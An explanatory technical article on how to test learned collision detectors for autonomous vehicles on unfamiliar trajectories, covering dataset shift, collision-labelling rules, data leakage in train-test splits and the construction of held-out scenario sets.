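# Testing whether learned collision detectors for autonomous vehicles work on unfamiliar trajectories

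## What is a learned collision detector, and what is an unfamiliar trajectory?

A learned collision detector is a classifier that scores how likely a particular vehicle, called the ego vehicle, is to collide in a given stretch of traffic. Its input may be a trajectory, which here means the positions, headings and speeds of the ego vehicle and nearby road users over a time window, usually a few seconds. The input may also be a path that the vehicle's planning software has proposed but the vehicle has not yet driven, or video from a forward-facing camera. Developers collect examples, label each one "collision" or "no collision", and adjust a model until its scores agree with the labels, rather than writing the decision rule by hand.

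Engineers use such detectors to compare driving software, trigger emergency braking, warn drivers, and find dangerous moments in millions of recorded trips. In all of these uses, the detector eventually encounters traffic unlike its training examples. The training distribution is the population of situations from which those examples came. A trajectory is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, when it comes from a population that differs from the training distribution in a way one can specify, such as a higher closing speed or a type of manoeuvre that the examples lacked. A detector can be perfect on familiar trajectories and bad on unfamiliar ones, so anyone who plans to rely on it needs to test it separately on unfamiliar trajectories.

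### Scores, thresholds and three kinds of detector

The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the detector flags a trajectory when the score is at or above a chosen threshold. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.75 for BADAS-2.0, a dashcam detector from the company Nexar. Three of the paper's example clips have scores of 0.99, 0.34 and 0.03, so only the first sets off an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would make the second set one off too. The detector in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) gives a separate score to each of several future moments and raises an alarm when any of them passes the threshold.

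Detectors differ most in how much of the story they get to see. Some judge a completed trajectory, after the fact. FutureRisk, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, propose as a safety score, reads four seconds of recorded movement, including everything that happened after the moment under judgement. It works out a risk for each nearby road user and combines the risks as

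R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₙ),

which is the chance that at least one of several independent dangers comes true. Two road users at 0.5 each give 0.75. A busy scene therefore scores higher than a quiet one for the sheer number of vehicles in it, and Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only where the surrounding traffic is the same. FutureRisk grades risk on a scale and has no built-in verdict, but its authors check the scores against collision labels, and with a threshold it does a detector's job.

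Other detectors, such as RiskMonitor, presented by Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, judge a plan before the vehicle drives it. At that point, the ego vehicle's intended path is available to the centimetre, while the movements of other road users can only be predicted.

Video detectors work from camera frames instead of the two paths. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as estimating, at each moment and from the frames so far, the probability that the ego vehicle will be in a collision within a fixed time. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) describes the newest model in that line, which takes two seconds of video from one forward camera, as sixteen small frames, and returns a collision-risk score along with estimates of the car's speed and path. Distance and speed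 are only implicit in the pixels, so a video detector's input can be unfamiliar in ways that a trajectory detector's cannot, for example because of a new lens or a wet windscreen.

Most video detectors also have to predict a collision before it happens. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) separates accident detection, where the whole recording is available, from accident prediction, where only the footage before the event is. Both tasks fit the definition of a collision detector used here, but performance on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

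### Why learn something that geometry can compute

Given the complete paths of two vehicles, a simple calculation can determine whether they collide. It places a box the size of each vehicle at its position at each instant and checks whether the boxes overlap. A learned detector is useful when an input to this calculation is missing, or when the question is broader than whether those two paths lead to a collision.

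The overlap check usually lacks other road users' future positions, so Xiong and colleagues tried running it on predicted ones. They labeled a plan a collision if it would bring the ego vehicle within 1 m of another road user's recorded position. They then applied the same rule to the positions that four different planners had predicted on nuScenes, a set of recorded real drives. Most of the plans that the rule flagged were collisions, but it flagged only 45–61% of all collisions. Every other plan scored exactly zero, so the score could not separate the remaining collisions from the safe plans.

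Perception also fails. In 10.6–20.7% of the collisions in the same experiment, depending on the planner, the planner had not detected the other object at all, so an overlap check could not have caught the collision.

Recorded trajectories provide both paths, but contact is a crude measure of danger. Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the ego vehicle's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. The overlap score dropped from 1 to 0 between two positions 2 cm apart. In another scenario, a planner's path reduced the ego vehicle's distance from another road user from 57.8 m to 3.4 m without contact inside the four-second window, and the overlap check returned zero throughout. The check can also miss a real contact because it samples the motion frame by frame. In one case, the vehicles touch at 4.0 s according to the dataset's label, but the overlap score stayed at zero in all 41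 frames.

The traditional way to detect near misses is to calculate time-to-collision, the time until contact if everyone keeps moving as they are, and raise an alarm when it falls below a fixed value. No single value suits every situation, because the warning a driver needs depends on the closing speed. In the formula that Luo and colleagues use as their physical reference, the time needed is the reaction time, plus the closing speed divided by the available braking, plus a small allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 s, braking of 5 m/s² and no allowance, a vehicle closing at 10 m/s needs 3 s of warning, and one closing at 25 m/s needs 6 s. A model that adapts the margin to the situation is an improvement in principle, but the adaptation may hold only for situations like those in its training data.

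### Four outcomes

Each trajectory in a test has one of four outcomes. A hit is a collision that the detector flags, and a missed collision is one that it does not flag. A false alarm is a collision-free trajectory that the detector flags, and a correct rejection is one that it does not flag. Recall, precision and the other usual measures are ratios calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

The number of hits and false alarms depends on how the clips are labelled as much as on the detector. Goldshmidt and colleagues (2025) count a near-collision that the driver avoided with an emergency manoeuvre as a positive example. An alarm before such an escape is therefore a hit, but it would be a false alarm if the label required contact. An alarm a tenth of a second before impact also counts as a hit, even though it comes too late to be of much use to anyone in the car.

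### Three ways in which the test can differ from training

Here, x is what the detector reads and y is the label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that researchers used different names for the same kind of shift. They classified shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y had changed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and test, but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the examples of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. For trajectories, an equivalent is a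 detector trained on city traffic and used on a motorway, where the speeds and gaps are new but the definition of a collision is the same. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies this kind of shift, with a fixed labelling rule and a changing population of trajectories. The worry there is that a rule learned from the training set alone will fit the regions where training trajectories are dense and do badly where the deployed system operates.

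In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. Suppose a detector reads only positions and speeds, and a car doing 15 m/s starts to brake hard 30 m short of a stationary queue. On dry asphalt, braking at 7 m/s², it stops in about 16 m. On ice, at 1.5 m/s², it needs 75 m, so it hits the queue. The detector receives identical numbers up to the moment of braking, but the right answer depends on road friction, which is not among its inputs. People can also cause a concept shift by changing the definition of a positive. Several older dashcam datasets count any visible accident as one. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed one of these datasets, DAD, and found that 150 of the 163 accidents they retained did not involve the ego vehicle. In two other datasets the share was 40.5% and 43.8%. A detector trained on the original labels will flag a crash two lanes away, and a test that counts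 only the ego vehicle's collisions will treat this as a false alarm.

The third change is in the base rate, the share of trajectories that are collisions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift if P(y) changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Randomly discarding safe drives until the two classes balance produces this kind of shift. The Nexar test set used in the 2025 BADAS work has 672 clips of each class, though collisions are far rarer on real roads. More often, the base rate and the inputs change together. Under Xiong and colleagues' labels, 7.4–8.1% of the plans they tested on recorded nuScenes drives were collisions, compared with 50.4% in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous encounters unlike those in the recorded drives. When collisions become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, even if the detector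 separates the two classes as well as before.

The distinction between these kinds of shift matters when designing a test, because the remedies differ. More varied training data can cure a covariate shift, and a new threshold may be enough for a changed base rate, but neither provides the friction reading needed on an icy road. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues that in practice recognising a shift matters more than determining its nature, which is reasonable advice for a vehicle on the road but less so for a test designer. Real deployments can also combine the changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that a simultaneous change in the inputs and in their relation to the label was too hard to solve at the time, and the imported car in its first British winter is arguably such a case.

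### The 15-metre rule

A toy example shows how a detector can make no errors in training and still be wrong almost everywhere else. One vehicle follows another, both at constant speed, and the situation counts as a collision if they will touch within 1.5 s. The correct rule is to divide the gap by the closing speed and flag a collision if the result is below 1.5 s.

If every training case closes at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 15 m in 1.5 s, so the rule "flag gaps under 15 m" gives the right answer every time. It is also simpler than the correct rule because it ignores speed. Both rules give the same answers on all the training data, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. The standard precaution of testing on a randomly held-out tenth of the examples will not help either, because those examples also close at 10 m/s and the simpler rule scores 100% on them.

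At other speeds, the rules give different results. If the follower closes at 25 m/s, a 30 m gap disappears in 1.2 s, and the 15-metre rule misses the collision. If the two vehicles travel at equal speed, a 10 m gap never closes, so the rule raises a false alarm.

| Closing speed | Gaps that lead to a collision | Errors of the 15-metre rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | none | false alarm at every gap under 15 m |
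| 5 m/s | under 7.5 m | false alarms between 7.5 m and 15 m |
| 10 m/s | under 15 m | none |
| 25 m/s | under 37.5 m | missed collisions between 15 m and 37.5 m |

The rule's errors are all missed collisions above 10 m/s and all false alarms below it. A tester who tried only slower variants would conclude that the detector is overcautious but otherwise safe. Testing only faster variants would suggest that it is unsafe because it is not cautious enough. At 25 m/s, the rule finds only 40% of the collisions if gaps are spread evenly.

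This is covariate shift because the labelling rule stays the same, but the base rate of collisions also changes. If gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 60 m, the share of cases that are collisions rises from a quarter at 10 m/s to five eighths at 25 m/s.

### Judging the unfamiliar and noticing it

A detector that had learned to divide the gap by the closing speed would generalise to 25 m/s, handling it correctly even if that speed never appeared in training. Different software might only store the fact that every training case closed at 10 m/s and flag 25 m/s as new. It would detect the unfamiliar trajectory but not whether a collision was coming. It would raise the same flag for a 30 m gap, which closes in 1.2 s, and for a 200 m gap, which closes in 8 s.

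Hodge and colleagues treat this recognition as a separate task, which engineers can build into the model or add around it as a second algorithm. They also distinguish inputs outside the system's intended conditions of use from inputs that are only unfamiliar to the model. For a car intended for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside those conditions, while a rare European sign is within them but may have appeared in too few pictures for the model to learn it. Similarly, an approach at 25 m/s is ordinary on a motorway but still unfamiliar to the 15-metre rule.

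Novelty is an imperfect guide to error. Some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, according to a 2025 survey of runtime monitors by Ferreira and colleagues, cited by Xiong and colleagues. In a case of the second kind from Hodge and colleagues, the sign was in the training images, but the training procedure, tuned for the best overall score, failed to teach it to the model. Recognising unfamiliar trajectories and generalising to them therefore have to be tested with different labels. Testing recognition requires only knowing which trajectories came from outside the training distribution, while testing generalisation requires establishing whether each unfamiliar trajectory is a collision.

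## How is it decided that a test trajectory is a collision?

Test trajectories rarely come from real crashes. Many are plans that no vehicle drove or recorded drives that somebody altered, so testers need a rule to decide which ones count as collisions. Most rely on overlap between vehicle outlines, a minimum gap, a simulator's record of contact, or the judgment of a person who watches a replay. These methods disagree surprisingly often, and a wrong label makes a correct answer from the detector look like a mistake.

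### Overlapping outlines

*Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026), a typical recent example, models the ego vehicle as a 4.1 by 1.9 m box and checks whether it overlaps the recorded boxes of other road users at six points along a planned path, half a second apart. If two cars of that size cross at right angles, each at 15 m/s, their boxes overlap for at most 0.4 s, so a collision can begin and end between two checks.

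Many planners output only positions, and early evaluation code assumed that the ego vehicle kept its initial heading. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, point out that this makes the check miss real collisions and report false ones when the vehicle turns. For example, after a car 4.1 m long and 1.9 m wide turns from north to east, it extends 2.05 m east of its centre, but the check still assumes 0.95 m. The check therefore misses a collision with a pedestrian 1.5 m east of the centre and reports a false one with a pedestrian 1.5 m north of it.

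The same code had another fault. Before checking for overlap, it converted other road users into occupied cells on a map. Each cell was 0.5 m square, so an object smaller than a cell could be enlarged to fill it. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, ran this check on the paths that human drivers had followed while recording the nuScenes drives. It marked about 2% of the samples as collisions, although those cars hit nothing. With 0.6 m cells, the share was 3.0% in the validation set and 4.8% in the training set. In the paper's illustrated example, the 0.5 m grid marked a drive as a collision, while a 0.1 m grid correctly showed none.

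An error of 2% is large compared with the collision rates that people measure with this check. Zhai and colleagues note that the gap between their own planner's collision rate, 0.19%, and the best competitor's, 0.14%, comes to two or three samples out of 4,819. The error could do more harm in training a detector. If 1% of the trajectories in a set are real collisions and the grid wrongly marks another 2% as collisions, two thirds of the positive examples are wrong. These false collisions cluster where the car passes close to something, and a detector can learn that pattern.

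Later work has only partly corrected this. Li and colleagues moved to a 0.1 m grid and estimated the car's heading from its path. They also counted any contact along a path as one collision. The older code averaged over time steps, so contact at one of six checks counted as a sixth of a collision. *SparseDrive* (2024) dropped the grid and tested the boxes directly, again with an estimated heading. *OmniScene* (2025) and *DriveMamba* (2026) do the same, and *PrismAD* (2026) adopts SparseDrive's setting. *OmniScene* adds that the 0.5 m grid can also miss contact with small obstacles, the opposite of the error that Zhai and colleagues found. *ExploreVLA* (2026) still reports its results under the two older protocols, and *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* keeps an older patch, which excludes any time step at which the human driver's own path already overlaps a box. This patch removes some false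 collisions, but it also discards any real collision the planner has at those time steps.

The choice of collision rule changes published results. VAD, a planner that works from camera images, has the same distance errors in Zhai et al. as in Li et al., so both evidently evaluated the same planned paths. But Zhai et al. report a collision rate of 0.24% at three seconds, while Li et al. report 0.67%. At one second, Zhai et al. report the higher rate, 0.07% compared with 0.04%. Another planner, UniAD, has a final step meant to steer its path away from obstacles, but under SparseDrive's box test this step raised the collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%.

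Even an exact box test detects collisions only with objects that have boxes. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that a path can leave the road and still have a collision rate of zero. Li and colleagues compared a version of UniAD with a simple model that had no camera input. Both had an average collision rate of 0.37% with other road users, but the model without cameras crossed the road edge in 2.93% of cases and UniAD in 1.59%. Counting road-edge crossings as collisions also produces false collisions, because some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes are drivable.

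A last weakness comes from replaying recorded traffic around a new path. The other road users cannot react, so they may hit a car that they would have avoided. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, but for driving policies rather than collision detectors. When their best policy followed new routes through 4,406 busy scenes, it collided in 14.09% of them when traffic was replayed and in 7.27% when nearby road users could respond. Roughly half the collisions in replayed traffic therefore depended on other road users being unable to react.

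### A safety distance

A wider margin catches contacts that an overlap test narrowly misses. In *DeepAccident*, a dataset of simulated crashes, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2023) count an accident when two objects come within 1 m of each other. Xiong and colleagues use the same margin for RiskMonitor. This rule misses few contacts, but it produces false positives where space is tight. For example, a car that moves slowly past a row of parked vehicles at a distance of 80 cm counts as colliding the whole way along. The margin also ignores speed, although a 1 m gap is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park.

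A distance-based collision rule depends on which points the distance is measured between. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), a plan collides if any of its points comes within 0.6 of another road user's recorded path. If that means metres between vehicle centres, the rule does not count every contact as a collision. For example, two cars 1.9 m wide can scrape along each other's sides with their centres 1.9 m apart, which is well over the threshold.

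*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a graded one. A gap under 0.1 m counts as a collision, a gap over 1 m counts as safe, and anything between gets a proportional score, so 0.55 m scores halfway. The gap is measured between the areas the boxes sweep through as they move, so that collisions between time steps aren't missed. With graded labels, similar trajectories near the boundary get similar scores, but anyone counting missed collisions still has to choose a cut-off, and trajectories just either side of it will again get opposite labels.

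### Contact recorded by a simulator

A simulator can record contact as it happens. Wang and colleagues built DeepAccident by sending pairs of simulated vehicles towards the same point at a junction. Each scenario ended when a collision occurred, the ego vehicle finished its route, or ten seconds had passed. Luo and colleagues took 8,279 four-second windows from this dataset and compared the recorded collisions with the results of a frame-by-frame overlap test.

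The two labels often disagreed. The boxes overlapped in 286 (4.3%) of the 6,630 windows without a recorded collision. The opposite error, a recorded collision without overlap, was much more common. The overlap-based score had an AUROC of 0.648 against the recorded collisions. AUROC is the probability that a random collision scores higher than a random collision-free trajectory, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. If the 4.3% also holds for the windows in that test, this AUROC implies that the boxes overlapped in only about a third of the recorded collisions. The missed contact described earlier was therefore not a rare case. FutureRisk gave it a score of 0.478, and an alarm at that moment would have counted as false under overlap labels.

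Gaps between frames may not be the only cause of missed contacts. Recordings might also stop at the first touch, leaving no later frame in which the boxes could overlap. Anyone with the data could check this guess by looking at the last frame before each missed contact.

Labels based on recorded contact still treat a near miss the same as an empty road, and tests on simulated datasets do not always use recorded contact as the label. In their own accident-prediction test, Wang and colleagues apply the 1 m rule to the true motion of the vehicles, so two papers can report collision results on DeepAccident using different definitions of a collision.

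### When the input contains the answer

Luo and colleagues' second dataset, Bench2Drive, has no recorded collision labels, so they labelled it with the overlap test. An earlier method by Lu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.990 on these labels, compared with 0.662 on DeepAccident, where the label was recorded contact.

Luo and colleagues flag the 0.990 result as circular. The method's input is a time-to-collision computed from the overlap test on the vehicles' actual future paths. This time is finite if the boxes overlap within the window, in which case the label is "collision". Otherwise it is infinite and the label is "no collision". A method could therefore match nearly every label just by passing its input through, even where the overlap test was wrong.

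FutureRisk's circularity is less obvious. It does not take that time-to-collision as input, but its training target comes from the same overlap test, so its score on Bench2Drive partly measures agreement with that test. Luo and colleagues therefore base their claims about collisions on DeepAccident's recorded labels.

### Human judgement

Human labellers can reject a collision that happened only because a replayed car failed to brake. To train a classifier of difficult situations, Bronstein and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo simulated a planning agent on recorded drives and asked labellers to mark when any realistic collision or close call occurred. They treated time steps within three seconds of the marked moment as positive examples and all others as negative. Only about 5,600 of the 145,000 trajectories (just under 4%) contained a collision or close call, so the team showed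 the classifier these more often during training.

The three-second rule produces some odd labels. A moment two seconds after a crash is positive, while a moment four seconds before it is negative, even if the crash was already hard to avoid. Because the labels combine collisions with close calls, they cannot be used to count the actual collisions that the classifier misses. The negative trajectories were not labelled separately, so any collision the labellers overlooked was used in training as a safe example.

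To stop information leaking from training into testing, Bronstein and colleagues trained the classifier on data collected at least three months before the data for their experiments. The gap keeps parts of the same drive from appearing in both sets. It does not ensure that the later trajectories are unfamiliar in any specified way, since their speeds and manoeuvres may be much the same.

The team then used the classifier to sort 82,198 test segments by difficulty. Every driving policy and the recorded human-supervised driving succeeded less often on segments with higher scores. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the classifier, because success also required staying on the road and on the route, and the test identified collisions by box overlap rather than by human labels.

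A related model in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) learned from 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples. A collision or near miss counted as positive only if the planner was responsible for it, so a case where another driver hits the planner's car from behind is a negative example.

### How a new label can imitate good or bad generalisation

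Suppose a tester has 1,000 trajectories from a new city. The ego vehicle touches something in 50 of them, passes within 1 m without contact in 150, and stays further away in 800. Two detectors were trained on examples labelled with the 1 m rule. Detector A applies the rule perfectly in the new city and flags all 200 close trajectories. Detector B partly fails there, flagging all 50 contacts but only 30 of the near passes. Below, recall is the share of positives that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged trajectories that are positive.

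| Detector | Test labels from the 1 m rule | Test labels from contact |
|---|---|---|
| A | recall 100%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 25% |
| B | recall 40%, precision 100% | recall 100%, precision 62.5% |

Under the original rule, A makes no errors and B misses most collisions. If the new city's trajectories are labelled by contact instead, A appears to have started raising false alarms and B looks like the better detector, even though neither the detectors nor the traffic has changed.

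Published comparisons contain the same ambiguity. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, RSS, a fixed formula for safe distances, scored 0.529 on DeepAccident and 0.662 on Bench2Drive. Because RSS involves no training, the improvement must come from the different traffic, the different labels, or both. GSSM, a learned risk model that had trained on neither dataset, went from 0.567 to 0.817. Since the datasets differ in both traffic and label rule, we cannot tell from these scores whether GSSM suits Bench2Drive's traffic better.

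The length of the warning period, the time before an event when an alarm counts as correct, matters in the same way. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested the same risk detector with shorter and longer periods. The measured warning time rose from 0.376 to 0.984 s with the longer period, which counted more frames as positive and gave credit for earlier alarms.

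### Checks before the test

The tester should apply one rule to both the training and test trajectories, with the same box sizes, time step, margin and warning period. If people labelled the training set, they should also label a sample of the test set, using the same instructions. The tester can also run the rule on crash-free human driving, as Zhai and colleagues did, because any collision it detects there is an error. Another useful check is to score a fixed formula such as RSS on both sets. If the formula's score changes a lot between them, a similar change in the detector's score is weak evidence about what the detector learned. If the label is calculated from the detector's inputs, the tester needs another source of labels, such as recorded contact.

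A second rule helps to find the doubtful cases. Someone should watch the trajectories where overlap and recorded contact disagree, those where the detector disagrees with the label, and a random sample of the rest. If the tester corrects labels only where the detector disagreed with them, every correction moves the result in the detector's favour, and the errors that the detector shares with the labels stay hidden.

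The tester should report separately how often the detector flags trajectories with contact, near misses (trajectories that come within a stated distance without contact), and trajectories that stay clear. In the example above, both detectors flag every trajectory with contact and none that stay clear, but detector A flags 100% of near misses and detector B flags 20%. With separate figures, readers can use the same results whether they consider near misses dangerous or consider flagging them a false alarm.

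## How is a held-out set of trajectory variants built?

Once there is a labelling rule, the tester decides which trajectories can be used to train the detector and which to keep for the test. A variant is a trajectory made or chosen to be unfamiliar in a stated way. A held-out variant set is a group of variants that developers don't use to train the detector, choose between models or set the threshold. It is hard to make sure that the variants differ in the stated way and in little else.

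### Splits that leak

The least demanding split is by frame. A developer cuts recordings into short windows, shuffles them, and puts perhaps 70% in the training set and the rest in the test set. If each window lasts 4 s and a new one starts every 0.1 s, consecutive windows share 97.5% of their data. Most test windows then have a near copy in the training set, so a detector can score well by memorizing the training data. Engineers call this leakage. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) trained a small neural network with increasing overlap between training and test windows and reported higher accuracy than with strictly separated windows.

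Leakage between training and test sets is common. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, and four others described similar causes of leakage. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) checked 128 standard time-series datasets and found 41 whose test set was not independent of the training set. In one of them, 37% of the test series were exact duplicates of training series.

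Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. They studied a task far from driving, in which phones work out their position in a mine from the magnetic field. The random split overstated precision by 0.14 compared with a test on a phone missing from training, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person. The ranking of input formats under the random split also did not predict their ranking under the harder tests, so a leaky split can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

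Splitting by scene keeps all windows from one recording together in either the training set or the test set, so the test set doesn't contain near copies of training windows. Collisions need extra care because each crash has two vehicles, and either can serve as the ego vehicle. If one car's view is in the training set and the other's is in the test set, the detector is tested on a crash it was trained on.

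### Place and date

Two different recordings can still show the same junction. NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, draws its training and test scenes from the same four cities. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM's first version lie within 4 m of a training scene. In nuScenes, about 85% of test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample, according to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023).

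Poh and colleagues made a new split that assigns each district entirely to the training set or the held-out set. They trained planners on the original split and on the new one, then compared the two versions of each planner on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three planners that use cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split. A planner that uses only the ego vehicle's motion scored 1.5 points lower. For the planner with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points in places where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

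When Poh and colleagues instead scored each version on its own test set, as is normal for a benchmark, the losses shrank to between 0.3 and 2.1 points, and the planner without sensors appeared to improve. The two test sets differed in difficulty, which hid most of the effect. A fair comparison of two training sets therefore requires the same test trajectories for both.

A video detector could recognise a junction just as these planners did. A detector that reads only relative positions and speeds is more like the planner without sensors, so a split by place should lower its score less, unless its input includes a map or absolute coordinates. The evidence on planners is also mixed. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from one planner's training data and found no drop on a benchmark that includes computer-generated views. Poh and colleagues did the same with two other planners, tested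 them on recorded scenes, and found that both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh.

A split by date includes changes that accumulate over time, but it rarely isolates any one of them. When Platte and colleagues returned to their mine after 34 months, they brought a newer phone and a person whose recordings the models had not trained on. A detector tested on next year's traffic will likewise encounter new car models, roadworks and perhaps new sensors together.

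### Manoeuvre, physical range, policy and dataset

A held-out set split by type of manoeuvre can contain either new combinations of familiar features or features missing from training. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) tested both, giving each road user in a set of recorded scenes one label for its own situation and one for its interactions with others. The error of a trajectory predictor, a model that forecasts where road users will go, rose by 5.0% when each label was familiar but the combination was new, and by 14.7% when at least one label was missing from training. A collision detector could similarly be tested on fast cut-ins after training on slow cut-ins and fast rear-end approaches or, for a harder test, after training without any cut-ins.

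The LongComp split assigns individual road users, rather than whole scenes, to training or test. This may suit path prediction, but for collision detection it can put one vehicle from a crash in the training set and the other in the test set.

Splitting trajectories by the range of a physical parameter is the simplest way to get a shift of known size. It also exposes shortcuts such as the 15-metre rule.

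A split by policy keeps all the driving produced by one planner or one group of drivers for the test. If one planner habitually brakes late and often collides, a detector can learn to treat that planner's late braking as the sign of a collision. With plans from four planners, as in the RiskMonitor experiments, a tester could train the detector on three and test it on the fourth, then repeat this with each planner held out in turn.

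Testing on a new dataset comes closest to what happens when a company buys a detector and installs it in its own cars. However, a new dataset usually changes the traffic, the sampling rate, the sensors and the labelling rule together, so a poor result is hard to trace to any one of them. This makes it more suitable as a final test than as a first one.

### Holding out the most dangerous scenes

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) wanted a severe test that used only real traffic. They took about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded driving, and scored each for danger. A road user's score adds up the worst values that several quantities reach during the scene, including its acceleration, its time-to-collision with others and the braking needed to avoid them.

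Scores based on recorded trajectories understate the danger when a driver brakes in time. The team also scored a what-if version of each road user's trajectory, in which that road user continues along its lane at constant speed while the others move as recorded. They kept the higher of the two scores for each road user, combined these into one score per scene, and held out the highest-scoring 20% of scenes.

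The models tested were trajectory predictors, so a "collision" in the results is a predicted path that runs into another road user's recorded path. The collision rate for one predictor, MTR, was 0.044 on familiar scenes and 0.100 on held-out ones. With a random split, the rates were nearly the same, at 0.062 and 0.061. MTR's average position error was also similar in familiar and held-out scenes, at 0.72 m and 0.74 m, so a tester who looked only at average error would have missed the rise in collisions. Some of that rise was unrelated to prediction, because the collision rate of the recorded paths themselves also rose, from 0.005 to 0.017. Either the held-out traffic was tighter or the measure counts some close passes as contact.

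The procedure needs changes before it can test a collision detector, because holding out the dangerous scenes also removes collisions from the training set. If scenes contain similar numbers of road users, the rates above imply that the held-out fifth contains nearly half of the recorded contacts. A detector trained on the remainder might fail because it had seen too few collisions, rather than because the test was unfamiliar. To distinguish these causes, the tester can train a second detector on a randomly selected training set with the same number of collisions and compare the two detectors.

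The danger score also uses time-to-collision and contact from the part of the recording after the moment of prediction, so selecting scenes by this score partly selects them by their label. The later LongComp work calculates its features only from the part before the moment of prediction, which is safer for testing a detector. Closing speed at the start of a manoeuvre is a suitable criterion, unlike the smallest gap reached during it.

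### Several shifts from the same recordings

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of split into a general method. One function describes each scenario, for example with a number, and another uses that description to select which scenarios to withhold. The paper applies the method three times to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, each time using 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

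One test set contains the scenarios that had the most background road users (those that human labellers had judged irrelevant to the ego vehicle), with these road users deleted. Another contains the scenarios with the highest danger scores, recalculated from the ego vehicle's point of view. The last comes from converting each road layout into a graph, grouping similar graphs, and holding out the groups furthest from the rest. An ordinary random split serves as a control. The table gives the average change for five trajectory predictors between familiar and held-out scenarios.

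| Held-out scenarios | Change in final position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High danger score | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layout | +13.0% | −5.4% |

All the deliberate shifts made the forecasts less accurate, but only one made the predicted paths collide more often. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, so they were unfamiliar but not especially dangerous. Deleting background road users may have lowered the collision rate by leaving fewer vehicles to hit. A tester who built only the road-layout set might conclude that unfamiliar traffic poses no problem.

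The relative change can also mislead. AutoBot, the second smallest of the five models, had the largest relative rise in collision rate on the dangerous scenarios, 44.7%. But its rate rose only from 0.022 to 0.032, while the larger Wayformer model's rate reached 0.066. Similarly, a weak detector can look stable because its recall was already low, so a report on a detector should give its recall on both sets as well as the difference.

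Navarro and colleagues measured collisions in forecasts, so their percentages are not estimates of how many collisions a detector would miss. Their recipe and random control can easily be used to test detectors, provided that each held-out set contains enough collisions. Recordings of ordinary driving rarely do, so testers will often have to add simulated collisions.

### Pairing an unfamiliar case with a familiar one

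Even a carefully chosen held-out set differs from the training set in more than one way. Dangerous scenes are often busier, for instance. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reduces this problem by matching each unfamiliar case with a familiar one. It uses 200 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, arranged in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, but one contains a kind of situation missing from the simulator's standard scenarios. The 17 new scenario classes include animals on the road, parked cars at odd angles, and walls painted with a picture of a road.

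The team ran seven learned driving policies, which are models that control the vehicle, and compared their success rates on the two halves of the pairs. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the formula for the change:

100 × (score on shifted routes − score on familiar routes) / score on familiar routes.

Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their original values. The policy TransFuser++, for example, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, a drop of 17.4 percentage points, or 22.2% of its original success rate.

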